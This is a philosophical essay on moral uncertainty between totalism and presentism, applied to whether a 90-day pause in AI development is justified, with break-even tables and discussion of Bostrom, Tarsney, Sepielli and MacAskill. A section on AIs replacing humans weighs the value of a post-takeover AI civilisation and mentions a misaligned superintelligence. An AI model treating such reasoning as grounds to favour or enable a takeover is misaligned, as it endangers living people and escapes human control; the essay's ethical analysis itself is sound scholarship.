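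Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader noticed that the go/no-go model would then justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance that everybody dies, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the model shows only which risks would raise life expectancy, and that calling them acceptable would be misleading. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers are the same.

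In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he replied more generally that he would not defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible complex view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". A moral parliament is an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate. This is a good reply for someone who is unsure between totalism and a person-affecting view, because they need to know what each view implies before combining them. But it also means that the 97% figure is only an input, and a moral parliament could combine the inputs differently from the expected-value rule.

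If living people want humanity to continue, as Kulveit's objection holds, extinction frustrates that wish as well as ending their lives, so it is a greater loss on any person-affecting view that counts people's wishes. If everyone cared about humanity's survival half as much as about their own, the loss to present people would be one and a half times as large, and the break-even risk reduction for a presentist would fall by a third. It isn't clear that people care this much. Another participant in the discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way.

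### The break-even points

To put both theories on the shared scale, count each life as one unit, whether it ends during the delay, ends in an extinction or never begins. Four quantities then decide the matter:

- D is the number of living people who die because of the delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, this is at most 15.3 million for 90 days.
- P is the number of people alive, 8.2 billion.
- N is the number of future people if humanity survives. Greaves and Ord's million-year estimate gives 70 trillion.
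- c is the person's credence in totalism, as before.

Both theories count P, but only totalism counts N. With lives in place of welfare, the earlier break-even formula makes delay the better option when

risk reduction > D / (P + cN)

| Credence in totalism | Calculation | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a convinced presentist) | 15.3 million / 8.2 billion | 0.19%, or 1 in 540 |
| 1% | 15.3 million / (8.2 billion + 700 billion) | 1 in 46,000 |
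| 100% (a convinced totalist) | 15.3 million / (8.2 billion + 70 trillion) | 1 in 4.6 million |

The theories disagree about the pause only if it lowers the risk by between 1 in 4.6 million and 0.19%, which is a wide range. Above 0.19%, the pause saves more living people than die because of it, and that alone is enough for a presentist to favour it. Below 1 in 4.6 million, even a convinced totalist opposes it.

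The exchange rate between the theories matters only inside that range, but there it matters a good deal. For a person with 1% credence in totalism, the break-even point rises from 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 5,200 if each unit counts for ten times as much on presentism as on totalism, and to about 1 in 1,000 if it counts for a hundred times as much. But no multiplier can push it above the presentist's break-even point of 0.19%, whereas the choice between Safe and Risky had no such limit.

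Even a very small credence in totalism moves the break-even point, which halves when cN equals P. This happens at a credence of about 1 in 8,500, far below the 1% minimum that Greaves and Ord suggest.

### How much could 90 days achieve?

Nobody has measured how much a 90-day pause would lower the risk of extinction, but Bostrom's assumption that safety research cuts the risk by a constant proportion each year allows a rough estimate. At 10% a year, 90 days of research cuts the risk by about 2.6% of its starting value. With a starting risk of 20%, that is about half a percentage point. The table gives the reduction in percentage points for several starting risks and rates of progress.

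| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 1% | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.79 | 3.1 |

The presentist's break-even point is 0.19 percentage points, and three of the nine entries exceed it (0.51, 0.79 and 3.1). In those three cases, the benefits to living people alone justify the pause. In the other six, a presentist would oppose the pause and a totalist would support it. A person with 1% credence in totalism has a break-even point of about 0.0022 percentage points, so she would support the pause in all nine cases, though only narrowly for the entry in the top left-hand corner.

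So someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous and that safety researchers are making decent progress can favour a 90-day pause without any view about future generations. The argument from a shared scale changes the verdict only for people who think the risk is low or safety research is slow.

Counting each life as one unit is crude and can mislead in either direction. Most people who die in any 90 days are old. If AI cured diseases without reversing ageing, these people would gain perhaps a few years each, whereas a typical person would lose decades to extinction. The presentist's break-even point would then be well below 0.19%. It would also be lower for anyone who thinks that extra centuries add less and less to the value of a life.

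Bostrom's own timing model implies a higher break-even point, of up to about 0.6%, mainly because everyone in his model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, while 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the population a year. The three entries that favoured the pause on presentism still do in his model, although the 0.51 entry does so only narrowly.

### Fewer future people, or fewer preventable deaths

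For the three expected lifespans considered earlier, the break-even points are:

| Future people | Presentist | 1% credence in totalism | Totalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 trillion (a million years) | 1 in 540 | 1 in 46,000 | 1 in 4.6 million |
| 7 trillion (100,000 years) | 1 in 540 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 460,000 |
| 700 billion (10,000 years) | 1 in 540 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 46,000 |

In the bottom row, a person with 1% credence in totalism needs about half the risk reduction that a presentist needs. Totalism still affects her decision, but it hardly swamps the other view.

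The share of deaths that AI could prevent, by contrast, affects D, which both theories include. If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, every break-even point in the table would halve. If it could prevent only a tenth, the presentist would favour the pause for any risk reduction above about 1 in 5,400, and the convinced totalist for any above about 1 in 46 million. The ratio between the two would still be about 8,500.

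New treatments take years to test and distribute, but this doesn't make D smaller if the pause simply moves the whole process back by 90 days. Suppose AI eventually prevents 60% of deaths, after a slow start. With the pause, each stage of that progress comes 90 days later, and over the whole period the extra deaths add up to 60% of 90 days' worth, about 9 million. A slow rollout spreads these deaths over more years without reducing their number, so D depends mainly on how many deaths AI would eventually prevent.

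In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right, D is probably more than half of the maximum for each 90 days of real delay. He nonetheless calls for a slower pace so that prevention can keep up with capabilities. His argument doesn't rely on the number of people who might live in the distant future.

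### Ten million years of delay

The third premise of the argument for a shared scale was that extinction is vastly worse on totalism than a delay is on either theory. So far the calculations have included only the living people who die during the delay, but a totalist may also care that a better future starts later.

In a 2003 paper on what he called astronomical waste, Bostrom estimated that our local supercluster of galaxies could support so many biological humans that every second of delay in settling it loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second. On the lower figure, a 90-day delay would lose nearly 80 quintillion potential people, a number so large that 15.3 million deaths is tiny in comparison. This might seem to be a reason to move as fast as possible.

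Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion for totalists. He held that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, the same expected loss as a 1% chance of losing all of it. A 90-day delay would lose about one four-billionth of that future, so by the same reasoning a totalist should accept the delay for any risk reduction above 1 in 4 billion.

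The premise also holds in the smaller, Earth-bound future. Ninety days is about one four-millionth of a million years, so if the pause removed 90 days from humanity's future, it would remove about 17 million of the 70 trillion lives. That would roughly double the convinced totalist's break-even point, to about 1 in 2.2 million. The actual loss should be smaller, because people would keep having children during the pause.

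Bostrom's 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it may seem. *Full speed ahead!* calls its focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of him. But he had already written in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should care about speed as well as safety, because living people can enjoy the benefits of advanced technology only if it arrives before they die. In 2026 he added a way to calculate the balance between speed and safety.

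### If AIs replaced humans

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has raised a more serious difficulty for the third premise. Totalism counts everyone's welfare, and AIs that replaced humans might have welfare too. Unlike an asteroid that sterilised the Earth, an AI takeover might leave a future full of other minds. If those minds had good lives, a totalist could not count all 70 trillion future lives as lost.

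Let w be the expected welfare of the AI future as a fraction of the welfare of the human one. The totalist loss is then N(1 − w), and delay is better when the reduction in the risk of an AI takeover exceeds

D / (P + cN(1 − w))

With c at 1%, the results are:

| Welfare of the AI future relative to the human one | Break-even risk reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 46,000 |
| Half | 1 in 23,000 |
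| 90% | 1 in 5,100 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Equal | 1 in 540 |

If the AI and human futures are equally good, totalism adds nothing to the case for delay, and only the deaths of living people count against a takeover. If the AI future is better, totalism counts in favour of the takeover. For a person with 1% credence in totalism, an AI future 1.2% better than the human one would outweigh the killing of all 8.2 billion people alive, so she would have no reason to accept even a day's delay to prevent a takeover. For a convinced totalist, an AI future about 0.012% better would be enough.

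AIs may have no experiences and therefore no welfare, but nobody knows this, so an uncertain totalist has to average over the possibilities. If there is a 50% chance that the AIs would have no welfare and a 50% chance that they would have as much as humans, then w is one half. The break-even point only doubles, and most of the case for delay remains. Denying that AIs have welfare is also hard to reconcile with the largest estimates of the future population. Bostrom's figure of 10^29 lives a second depends on computer-based minds having valuable lives, so anyone who uses it to increase N can't dismiss the welfare of AIs merely because they run on computers.

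A better reply is that humans who kept control could create happy digital minds on purpose. An AI that took over while pursuing some unrelated goal would produce welfare only by accident, and might produce suffering, so w could be small or even negative. But human societies have rarely made total welfare their aim, and they may not start when they settle other planets. It seems reasonable to expect more welfare in a human-led future, but hard to be confident that there would be vastly more.

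The kind of catastrophe the pause would prevent also matters. If terrorists used an AI model to design a disease that killed everyone, there might be no AI civilisation afterwards, in which case Barnett's objection would not apply. The objection also doesn't change the presentist's calculation, because AIs that do not exist at the time of the choice do not count on presentism. A takeover that kills everyone alive is therefore just as bad even if an AI civilisation follows. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. If half of humanity could expect to survive, the presentist's break-even point for preventing a takeover would double, to 0.37%.

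Barnett's objection is at least as serious a problem for the whole argument as the doubts about the exchange rate. Even if totalism and presentism assign exactly the same value to a living person's welfare, we might still not know whether totalism favours delay, because that depends on the minds that would follow us.

### Pauses that don't lower the risk

All of these calculations assume that the pause lowers the risk. Bostrom lists many ways it could raise it instead. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Work may move to less cooperative states or to military projects. Hardware may keep improving during the pause, so AI advances more abruptly when it ends. He regards a voluntary pause by a developer with a lead as relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement agency and ends by itself when competitors catch up.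 Anthropic's 14-day wait resembles this kind of pause, although Bostrom wrote that it was unclear who was ahead and that any lead was only a few months. Amodei's 60 to 90 days would be a legal requirement, and so more exposed to the problems Bostrom associates with government action.

There is a little evidence about what a developer does with extra time. According to The Straits Times, Amodei said that postponing the next model let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This work is useful, but it is hard to convert into a change in the probability of extinction.

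The uncertainty affects the two theories' verdicts very differently. Suppose the pause either lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points or raises it by the same amount. A presentist opposes it either way, because even the reduction is smaller than the 0.19 points needed to justify the pause. A person with 1% credence in totalism should favour the pause if she is more than about 51% confident that it will help. If she is 40% confident, the pause raises the risk by 0.02 percentage points on average. On totalism, that is an expected loss of 14 billion future lives, about 900 times the number of people who would die because of the delay.

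## Two theories that differ only in what they count

In the calculations for the pause, a living person's life was worth one unit on both totalism and presentism. The best argument for using the same value comes from pairs of theories that seem to differ only in whose welfare they count. MacAskill and colleagues call these varied-extension cases (a term's extension is the set of things it applies to) and develop the idea with an example about animals.

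### Humans and other animals

Two forms of utilitarianism have the same account of welfare, and both tell us to maximise the total. One counts only humans. The other counts all sentient creatures, and gives an animal's life half the value of a human life. Suppose that only three outcomes are possible. If a human life is worth the same on both theories, the values are:

| | Humans only | All sentient creatures |
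|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

This looks obviously right. The theories disagree about the third outcome because it contains animals, and they have no reason to disagree about the second. Someone who switched from the first theory to the second would find much more value in the world, but she would have no reason to change her mind about humans.

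The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a different way of comparing theories, which gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst options. He thought of this as fair competition, like giving each voter one vote however strongly they feel. If the rule covers all possible options, the numbers become:

| | Humans only | All sentient creatures |
|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 |
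| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 100 |

A human life is now worth a fifth as much on the second theory as on the first, so anyone who comes to believe that animals matter must also conclude that humans matter much less than she thought. With 8,000 animals instead of 800, a human life would be worth 1/41 as much. Lockhart's rule, like the variance method, doesn't take into account what a theory's numbers measure. MacAskill and colleagues say that any such method has the same effect.

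They add the case of Meursault, who reads nihilist literature and stops believing first in the value of art, then in reasons to help other people, and finally in the value of his own happiness. Less and less seems to be at stake for him. But on Lockhart's rule, each loss makes whatever remains more important, until the last loss removes all the value at once.

A defender of the rule could dismiss these intuitions, but that would make it harder to answer a sceptic such as Hudson, because similar intuitions were a large part of the reason for thinking that we can compare theories at all.

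MacAskill and colleagues conclude only that someone who gives humans the same value on both theories isn't making a mistake. That is enough to refute Lockhart's rule as an account of how theories really compare, because the rule allows only one comparison. But the argument about AI is meant to guide anyone with a small credence in totalism, so it requires the stronger claim that people ought to give humans the same value on both theories, or at least ought to think this comparison the most likely.

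### The same table for future people

If we replace humans with living people and animals with future people, and count each good life as one unit, we get:

| | Presentism | Totalism |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 people alive now die at once, and nobody follows | 0 | 0 |
| They live, and nobody follows | 100 | 100 |
| They live, and 800 people follow | 100 | 900 |

All-creatures utilitarianism is humans-only utilitarianism plus a term for animals, just as totalism is presentism plus a term for future people. The agreement premise holds the shared term fixed.

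In this small example, Lockhart's rule would make a living person worth a ninth as much on totalism as on presentism. With 8.2 billion living people and 70 trillion future ones, the fraction is about one 8,500th. So a presentist who became convinced that future people count would have to conclude that her friends and neighbours mattered one 8,500th as much as she had believed. That is hard to accept, which is a good reason to prefer the agreement premise to Lockhart's rule. But it doesn't rule out more moderate exchange rates, such as two to one.

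### Clara's doubts about beauty

Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, tries to explain why such comparisons hold by appealing to what has value according to the theories. Sepielli, by contrast, tested for matching ratios.

Clara is certain that consequentialism is true, and that pleasure is good and pain is bad. She is unsure whether beauty also has value of its own. On one of her theories, only pleasure counts. On the other, pleasure and beauty both count, and the theory itself says how much beauty is worth how much pleasure. Tarsney calls a unit of pleasure a hedon. He then defines an aestheton as the amount of beauty that has the same value as one hedon on the second theory. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is h, the expected value of an option O is

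EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − h) × aesthetons(O)

Pleasure counts in full because both theories value it. Clara discounts beauty by the chance that it is worthless. Suppose h is 0.7 and a town can build either a garden that would produce 10 hedons and 20 aesthetons or a swimming pool that would produce 15 hedons and no beauty. The garden is worth 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 16, so Clara should prefer it, even though she thinks beauty probably has no value.

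If presentism replaces the pleasure-only theory and totalism replaces the other theory, the formula becomes present people's welfare plus c times future people's welfare, where c is the person's credence in totalism. Every break-even point for the pause is calculated from this sum.

Clara also gives Tarsney an answer to Hudson's example of pleasure and self-realisation. In that example, a person has 0.6 credence that only pleasure is good and 0.4 that only self-realisation is. She can have 10 units of pleasure and 2 of self-realisation, or 9 of pleasure and 30 of self-realisation. Hudson argued that the two goods have no common measure, since she is sure that one of them is worthless. Clara has a common measure because both goods have value under one of her theories, which includes a rate of exchange between them. That theory may be false, but her credence in it still gives her a reason to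 use its rate.

Totalism also gives a rate, since it values a unit of welfare in a future life exactly as much as a unit in a present one. The comparison therefore doesn't require the conversion that Hudson thought impossible, between goods that no single theory values both of, but it does require a reason to think that present people's welfare, which both theories value, has the same value on each.

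### Comparability classes

Tarsney uses "comparability class" for a group of theories whose shared content lets us compare amounts of value between them. The shared content can be something other than a good, such as a threshold for applying prohibitions. For example, David believes that some acts are absolutely forbidden, and that a prohibition applies whenever he is more than 50% confident that its conditions hold. He could kill Thomas to stop him from killing ten innocent people. But Thomas may not be responsible for his actions, and David is unsure whether it is permissible to kill an innocent threat, meaning someone who is a threat through no fault of their own. If he thinks it 70% likely that Thomas is innocent and 60% likely that killing an innocent threat is forbidden, killing Thomas has a 42% chance of breaking the prohibition. Both of his moral theories include the 50% threshold,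 so he can apply it to his moral and factual doubts together and conclude that he may act.

Tarsney tentatively suggests that people should weigh their theories against each other within a comparability class, but may need another method, such as taking their best guess, to choose between classes. For someone with 30% credence in totalism and 70% in presentism, the case for the 90-day pause depends heavily on whether the two theories belong to the same class. If they do, she should favour the pause when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 1.4 million. If they don't, and she takes her best guess, she should follow presentism and require a reduction of 1 in 540.

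Tarsney concedes that comparability classes may turn out to be "few, small, and far between". This doesn't matter much for his purpose, because a few clear cases are enough to refute people who say that we should never weigh moral theories against each other. But the agreement premise requires totalism and person-affecting ethics to be one of those cases.

### Beliefs about what value is

Tarsney stipulates that Clara's two theories "differ not at all in the grounds they offer" for the value of pleasure, or in anything else they imply about it, so the case requires more than two theories that both value pleasure.

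Tarsney describes a person for whom the condition fails. She leans towards the view that only pleasure is good, because she thinks some experiences are good in themselves, whatever anyone believes or wants. If she is wrong about that, she thinks morality can only be the pursuit of whatever we happen to value in a distinctively moral way, which includes knowledge, beauty and friendship as well as pleasure. Both theories value pleasure, but her belief in the first depends on accepting moral realism (roughly, that moral facts hold independently of our attitudes) and her belief in the second on rejecting it. Tarsney sees no obvious reason to think a unit of pleasure has the same value on both theories.

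Uncertainty about the nature of value is harmless if it is independent of uncertainty about what has value. Suppose that someone divides her credence evenly between totalism and presentism, and also between realism and anti-realism. If the two questions are independent, future people's welfare gets half the weight of present people's, however much value matters under realism, because the same mixture of realist and anti-realist value applies to both groups. Now suppose instead that 90% of her credence in totalism is combined with realism, and 90% of her credence in presentism is combined with anti-realism.

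| How much a unit of welfare matters under realism, compared with anti-realism | Weight of future welfare if the questions are independent | Weight of future welfare if they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as much | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ten times as much | 0.50 | 0.83 |

This pattern of belief may be fairly common. A person who thinks happiness makes the universe better, whoever has it, will find totalism natural. A person who thinks morality grew out of people's concern for one another is more likely to doubt that morality includes people who may never exist. Tarsney's exception could therefore apply to many of the people the argument about AI is meant for.

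The exception doesn't always favour presentism. In the bottom row, totalism gains weight because it is true mainly in the cases where everything matters more. Even with a weight of 0.17, future people would dominate the calculation if they outnumbered the living by thousands to one. The gap between realist and anti-realist value would have to be far larger than ten to one to prevent this.

### A loop of three theories

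MacAskill and colleagues object that shared goods can give contradictory comparisons once a person takes three theories seriously. Their example uses pleasure, knowledge and beauty:

- On the first theory, pleasure and knowledge have value, and a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge.
- On the second, knowledge and beauty have value, and a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty.
- On the third, beauty and pleasure have value, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

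Suppose a unit of pleasure is worth 1 on the first theory, and therefore so is a unit of knowledge. If knowledge has the same value on the first and second theories, it is worth 1 on the second, and so is beauty. If beauty has the same value on the second and third theories, it is worth 1 on the third, which makes pleasure worth ½ there. But if pleasure has the same value on the first and third theories, it must be worth 1 on the third.

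So we can't hold all three goods constant. We can choose any two, but the choice affects what a person should do. For someone with a credence of one third in each theory, a unit of each good has the following expected value:

| Goods held constant | Pleasure | Knowledge | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and beauty | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pleasure and knowledge | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Pleasure and beauty | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

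If she can have either 5 units of knowledge or 4 units of beauty, she should choose knowledge according to the top row and beauty according to the other two.

Tarsney's paper on Clara avoids the loop by requiring the exchange rates to be consistent. In the fuller account that MacAskill and colleagues discuss, he says a person should assume that a good has the same value whatever else is valuable, unless she has some belief that explains a difference. She might think, for instance, that beauty matters more in a world where knowledge has no value. Someone who accepts all three exchange rates without such an explanation is being irrational.

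MacAskill and colleagues answer that Tarsney's solution begs the question, because it requires beliefs about how theories compare and the sceptic denies that we need any. They draw an analogy with scepticism about the external world, where a good reply should explain how we know that we have hands, not just show that the belief that we are brains in vats is equally unjustified.

The objection succeeds against Tarsney's account as a general explanation of why comparisons hold. It is weaker against the agreement premise, because totalism, presentism and necessitarianism don't form a loop. Any two of them give equal weight to the people they both count, so comparing two of the theories directly gives the same answer as comparing them through the third. A loop could arise if someone also took seriously a view on which future people count for half.

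The charge of begging the question is harder to answer. If Tarsney's explanation assumes that the theories agree about present people, it can't be a reason to believe they do, so the premise again depends on intuition.

### Good for the world or good for someone

The comparison with animals is also less exact than it looks in the tables. Humans-only utilitarianism never counts an animal's welfare, whereas presentism counts Ben's welfare fully from the moment he exists. A presentist can accept that Ben is the kind of being who matters, but she thinks his future happiness is no reason to bring him into existence. This looks like a disagreement about what welfare gives us reason to do, as well as about whose welfare counts.

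Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, describes Narveson's position as a claim about the form a utilitarian principle should take. An impersonal principle might be "We ought to increase happiness," and a person-affecting one might be "It is better to do what affects people for the better." Both principles favour giving Ann another happy year, the first because the world will contain more happiness and the second because Ann will be better off.

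Defenders of person-affecting views often regard this difference as fundamental. Bader opens *Person-affecting utilitarianism* with the philosopher Bennett's remark that people who think in terms of amounts of happiness both regret that a person lacks happiness and "deplore the situation where some happiness lacks a person." In *Person-affecting moralities*, Holtug (2004) sums up the impersonal view as the claim that "welfare is good, period", whether it comes from benefiting existing people or from creating new ones.

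Frick's *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020) makes the contrast more precise. The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy, but do have reason not to create people who would be miserable. Frick thinks philosophers have failed to explain it because they treat well-being as something to be "promoted". He proposes instead that "our reasons to confer well-being on people are conditional on their existence".

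Promises have a similar structure. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. On Frick's account, we likewise have a reason to make sure that if a person exists, she is happy. We satisfy this condition if we never create her, but violate it if we create her and she is miserable. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise the account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

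If totalists value welfare as a contribution to the world and person-affecting theorists value it for the person's sake, the two theories have different grounds for valuing Ann's extra year. In that case, they don't meet the condition that Tarsney built into Clara's case, even though both count the year as good.

A totalist can reply that she also values welfare for people's sake. She wants Ben to exist because his life would be good for him, and she adds up lives only to keep track of how many people would benefit. *Against Conditional Beneficence* argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts "state-regarding" reasons with "bearer-regarding" ones. In one sense, a state-regarding reason is a reason to bring valuable things into existence. A totalist can accept such reasons without caring about people only as containers for happiness. If she has the same concern for Ann as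 a presentist does and only extends it to Ben, the comparison with animals is fair after all.

So the agreement premise is more secure for totalists who start from concern for individuals than for those who start from the thought that a universe with more happiness is better.

### Does a different reason mean a different amount?

Two theories can explain something differently and still agree on how much of it there is. Many eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid, and later physicists explained it as the motion of particles. Both groups could agree on how much heat it takes to warm a litre of water, because they could measure it without settling what heat was.

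Nobody can measure value in this way, but moral judgements may partly substitute for measurement. Suppose a person is sure she should break an important promise to save Ann's sight, but unsure whether Ann's sight matters because it is good for Ann or because it makes the world better. Both answers have to explain the same judgement, so if her view of promises stays fixed, she has no reason to think Ann's sight matters more on one answer than on the other. MacAskill and colleagues consider comparisons between theories most compelling in cases like this, where someone has a whole moral outlook and is unsure about only one issue.

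The method works less well for pure totalism and pure presentism. Both hold that only welfare matters, so the person cannot compare welfare with the value of keeping a promise, and her judgements about living people give only ratios. She may then lack the support that Inti had in Aboodi's *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons*, where both hypotheses came from Inti's own intuitions.

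Frick's proposal doesn't determine the size either. Making a reason conditional specifies when it applies, but a reason that applies only if Ann exists could be weak or strong once she does. A presentist could accept everything Frick says about the source of our reasons and give Ann's welfare the same value a totalist does, or ten times as much.

Sometimes the explanation of a value does determine its amount. Tarsney imagines Simone, who is unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or a view that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of well-being. If they get double weight because deprivation is bad beyond the suffering it causes, badly off people count for more than they do on utilitarianism. If it is because well-off people can't reasonably demand as much concern from others, well-off people count for less than on utilitarianism and badly off people count the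 same. If there is no further reason, Tarsney thinks Simone can still say that the interests of the badly off have between one and two times the weight they have on utilitarianism, which is often enough to reach a decision.

Some philosophers think the reasons behind totalism and person-affecting views differ in strength. *The Time Relative Account of Interests* endorses a view on which both impersonal and individual-affecting reasons exist, but the reason to benefit a particular individual is sometimes stronger than the impersonal reason to produce the same amount of well-being.

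A combined view like this could supply the exchange rate. MacAskill and colleagues describe Abel, who doesn't know whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but is sure how he would trade one against the other if both did. They think he can reasonably use that trade-off to compare a theory on which only pleasure matters with one on which only achievement does. By the same reasoning, suppose someone thinks individual-affecting reasons would be twice as strong as impersonal ones if both existed. They should then give a unit of Ann's welfare twice as much value on presentism as on an impersonal totalism.

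The agreement premise would then be false, but a ratio of two to one would change little. For someone with 1% credence in totalism, the break-even point for the pause would rise from 1 in 46,000 to about 1 in 24,000. In the choice between Safe and Risky, the credence in totalism needed to favour Safe would rise from 1% to 2%.

A much larger ratio isn't absurd, however. At about a hundred to one, totalism needs roughly even odds to favour Safe. That ratio means that giving Ann one more good year would matter as much as creating a new person who would have a hundred equally good years. Many people who are drawn to Narveson's slogan would probably accept a ratio at least that high.

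Others may refuse to name any ratio. MacAskill and colleagues contrast Abel with Beth, who is certain that pleasure and achievement would be impossible to weigh against each other even if both had value. They think she can reasonably conclude that a pleasure-only theory and an achievement-only theory are incomparable too. A person could take the same attitude to what is good for Ann and what is good for the world. That person would have no ratio for comparing the two theories, and if they acted on the theory they thought most likely, a 1% credence in totalism would not affect their view of the pause.

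## Saving two lives under utilitarianism and prioritarianism

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it, whereas utilitarians give equal benefits equal weight. Yet the two theories agree on some ratios. If two people are equally well off and have the same amount to gain, both theories imply that saving both is twice as good as saving one, and that a 50% chance of saving both is as good as saving one for certain. Treating this as agreement about the value of a life, and using that value as a common unit, leads to contradictions. This matters for totalism and presentism because their clearest agreement is also about ratios.

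### From equal ratios to equal amounts

In 2009 Sepielli proposed a test for when two theories share a unit. As Hedden presents it, one looks for three options, A, B and C, that both theories rank in that order. Let V1 be an option's value on the first theory and V2 its value on the second. If

(V1(A) − V1(B)) / (V1(B) − V1(C)) = (V2(A) − V2(B)) / (V2(B) − V2(C))

then

V1(A) − V1(B) = V2(A) − V2(B)

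In the two-lives case, A is saving both people, B is saving one and C is saving neither. Both ratios are 1, so according to the test, saving the second person is worth the same on both theories.

The test does not depend on what the options are. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* therefore groups it with Lockhart's rule, as a method that relies on the structure of theories' values, not with the proposals of Ross and Tarsney.

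### Annie and Betty

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length in years, while a utilitarian counts every year equally. Annie and Betty are the same age, and a drug would give each of them nine more years.

| Age now | Age at death with the drug | Gain per person, utilitarianism | Gain per person, prioritarianism | Utilitarian units per prioritarian unit |
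|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 9 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 9 |
| 64 | 73 | 9 | 8.54 − 8 = 0.54 | 16.5 |

MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5, which makes the second rate 18. As a shortcut, the rate for a life that goes from a years to b years is √a + √b, which for the 16-year-olds is 4 + 5 = 9.

At both ages, saving two people is twice as good as saving one on either theory, so the test applies to both rows. The first row implies that a prioritarian unit is worth 9 utilitarian units. Saving a 64-year-old is then worth 0.54 × 9, or about 4.9 utilitarian units, on prioritarianism. But the second row implies that it is worth 9.

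The contradiction can change a decision. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug that would give a 16-year-old nine more years or a 64-year-old twelve, and she has credence one half in each theory. Utilitarianism favours the older patient by 3 units, and prioritarianism favours the younger one by 0.28. The test supports both a rate of 9 utilitarian units per prioritarian unit and a rate of 16.5. At a rate of 9, the prioritarian difference is worth 2.5 utilitarian units, so she should treat the older patient. At 16.5 it is worth 4.7, so she should treat the younger one.

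Sepielli withdrew the test in his 2010 doctoral thesis because of this objection. The contradiction that Hedden derived from totalism and the average view is of the same kind, and he credits Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman with sketching the problem independently. Hedden points out that some pairs of theories may not agree on even one ratio, in which case the test can't be applied.

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism agree about any two patients of the same age, but not about patients of different ages. Saving the 16-year-old for nine years is as good as saving the 64-year-old for the same time under utilitarianism, but 1.8 times as good under prioritarianism. The test misses this disagreement because it covers only one ratio at a time. A stricter test would require the theories to agree on every ratio in the area they are supposed to share, and these two would fail it.

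Another way to avoid the contradiction is to use a single comparison to set the scale. Sepielli briefly suggested that the difference in value between two precisely described actions, such as listening to music and killing for fun, might define a unit of value, as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. MacAskill and colleagues reply that moral theories disagree too much for this to work. An egoist and a utilitarian, for instance, disagree greatly about how much those two actions differ in value.

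In his thesis, Sepielli uses the links between moral concepts to compare theories. If two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, perhaps they give equal weight to the reasons against it. Hedden objects that theories can differ about blame for unrelated reasons, such as their views on free will. On some consequentialist theories, whether to blame someone depends on what the blame would achieve. A totalist would also consider how blaming someone now might affect future generations, so totalism and presentism could recommend different amounts of blame for a killing even if they gave the victim's life the same value.

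### One rate for all living people

Totalism and presentism pass the stricter test as long as the options affect only people who are alive now. Suppose an option changes these people's welfare by g1, g2, g3 and so on. The change in value is

- g1 + g2 + g3 + … on totalism
- k × (g1 + g2 + g3 + …) on presentism

where k is the size of presentism's unit compared with totalism's. Dividing the second sum by the first always gives k, whoever benefits and by however much. If a year of life is equally good at any age, nine more years for a 16-year-old and nine more for a 64-year-old give the same rate. Necessitarianism has a constant rate too, provided the options affect only people who will exist anyway.

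The restriction to living people is essential. Suppose option A gives Ann one more good year and also leads to the birth of a child who has 50 good years. Option C does neither, and option B is a coin toss between A and C. Both theories rank A above C and place B exactly halfway between them. Sepielli's original test would therefore treat the gap between A and C as equally large on both theories. But if a year of Ann's life is worth one unit on both, that gap is 51 on totalism and 1 on presentism. To avoid this mistake, one has to know that the theories disagree about the child, and one can't learn that from the ratios of the gaps between options.

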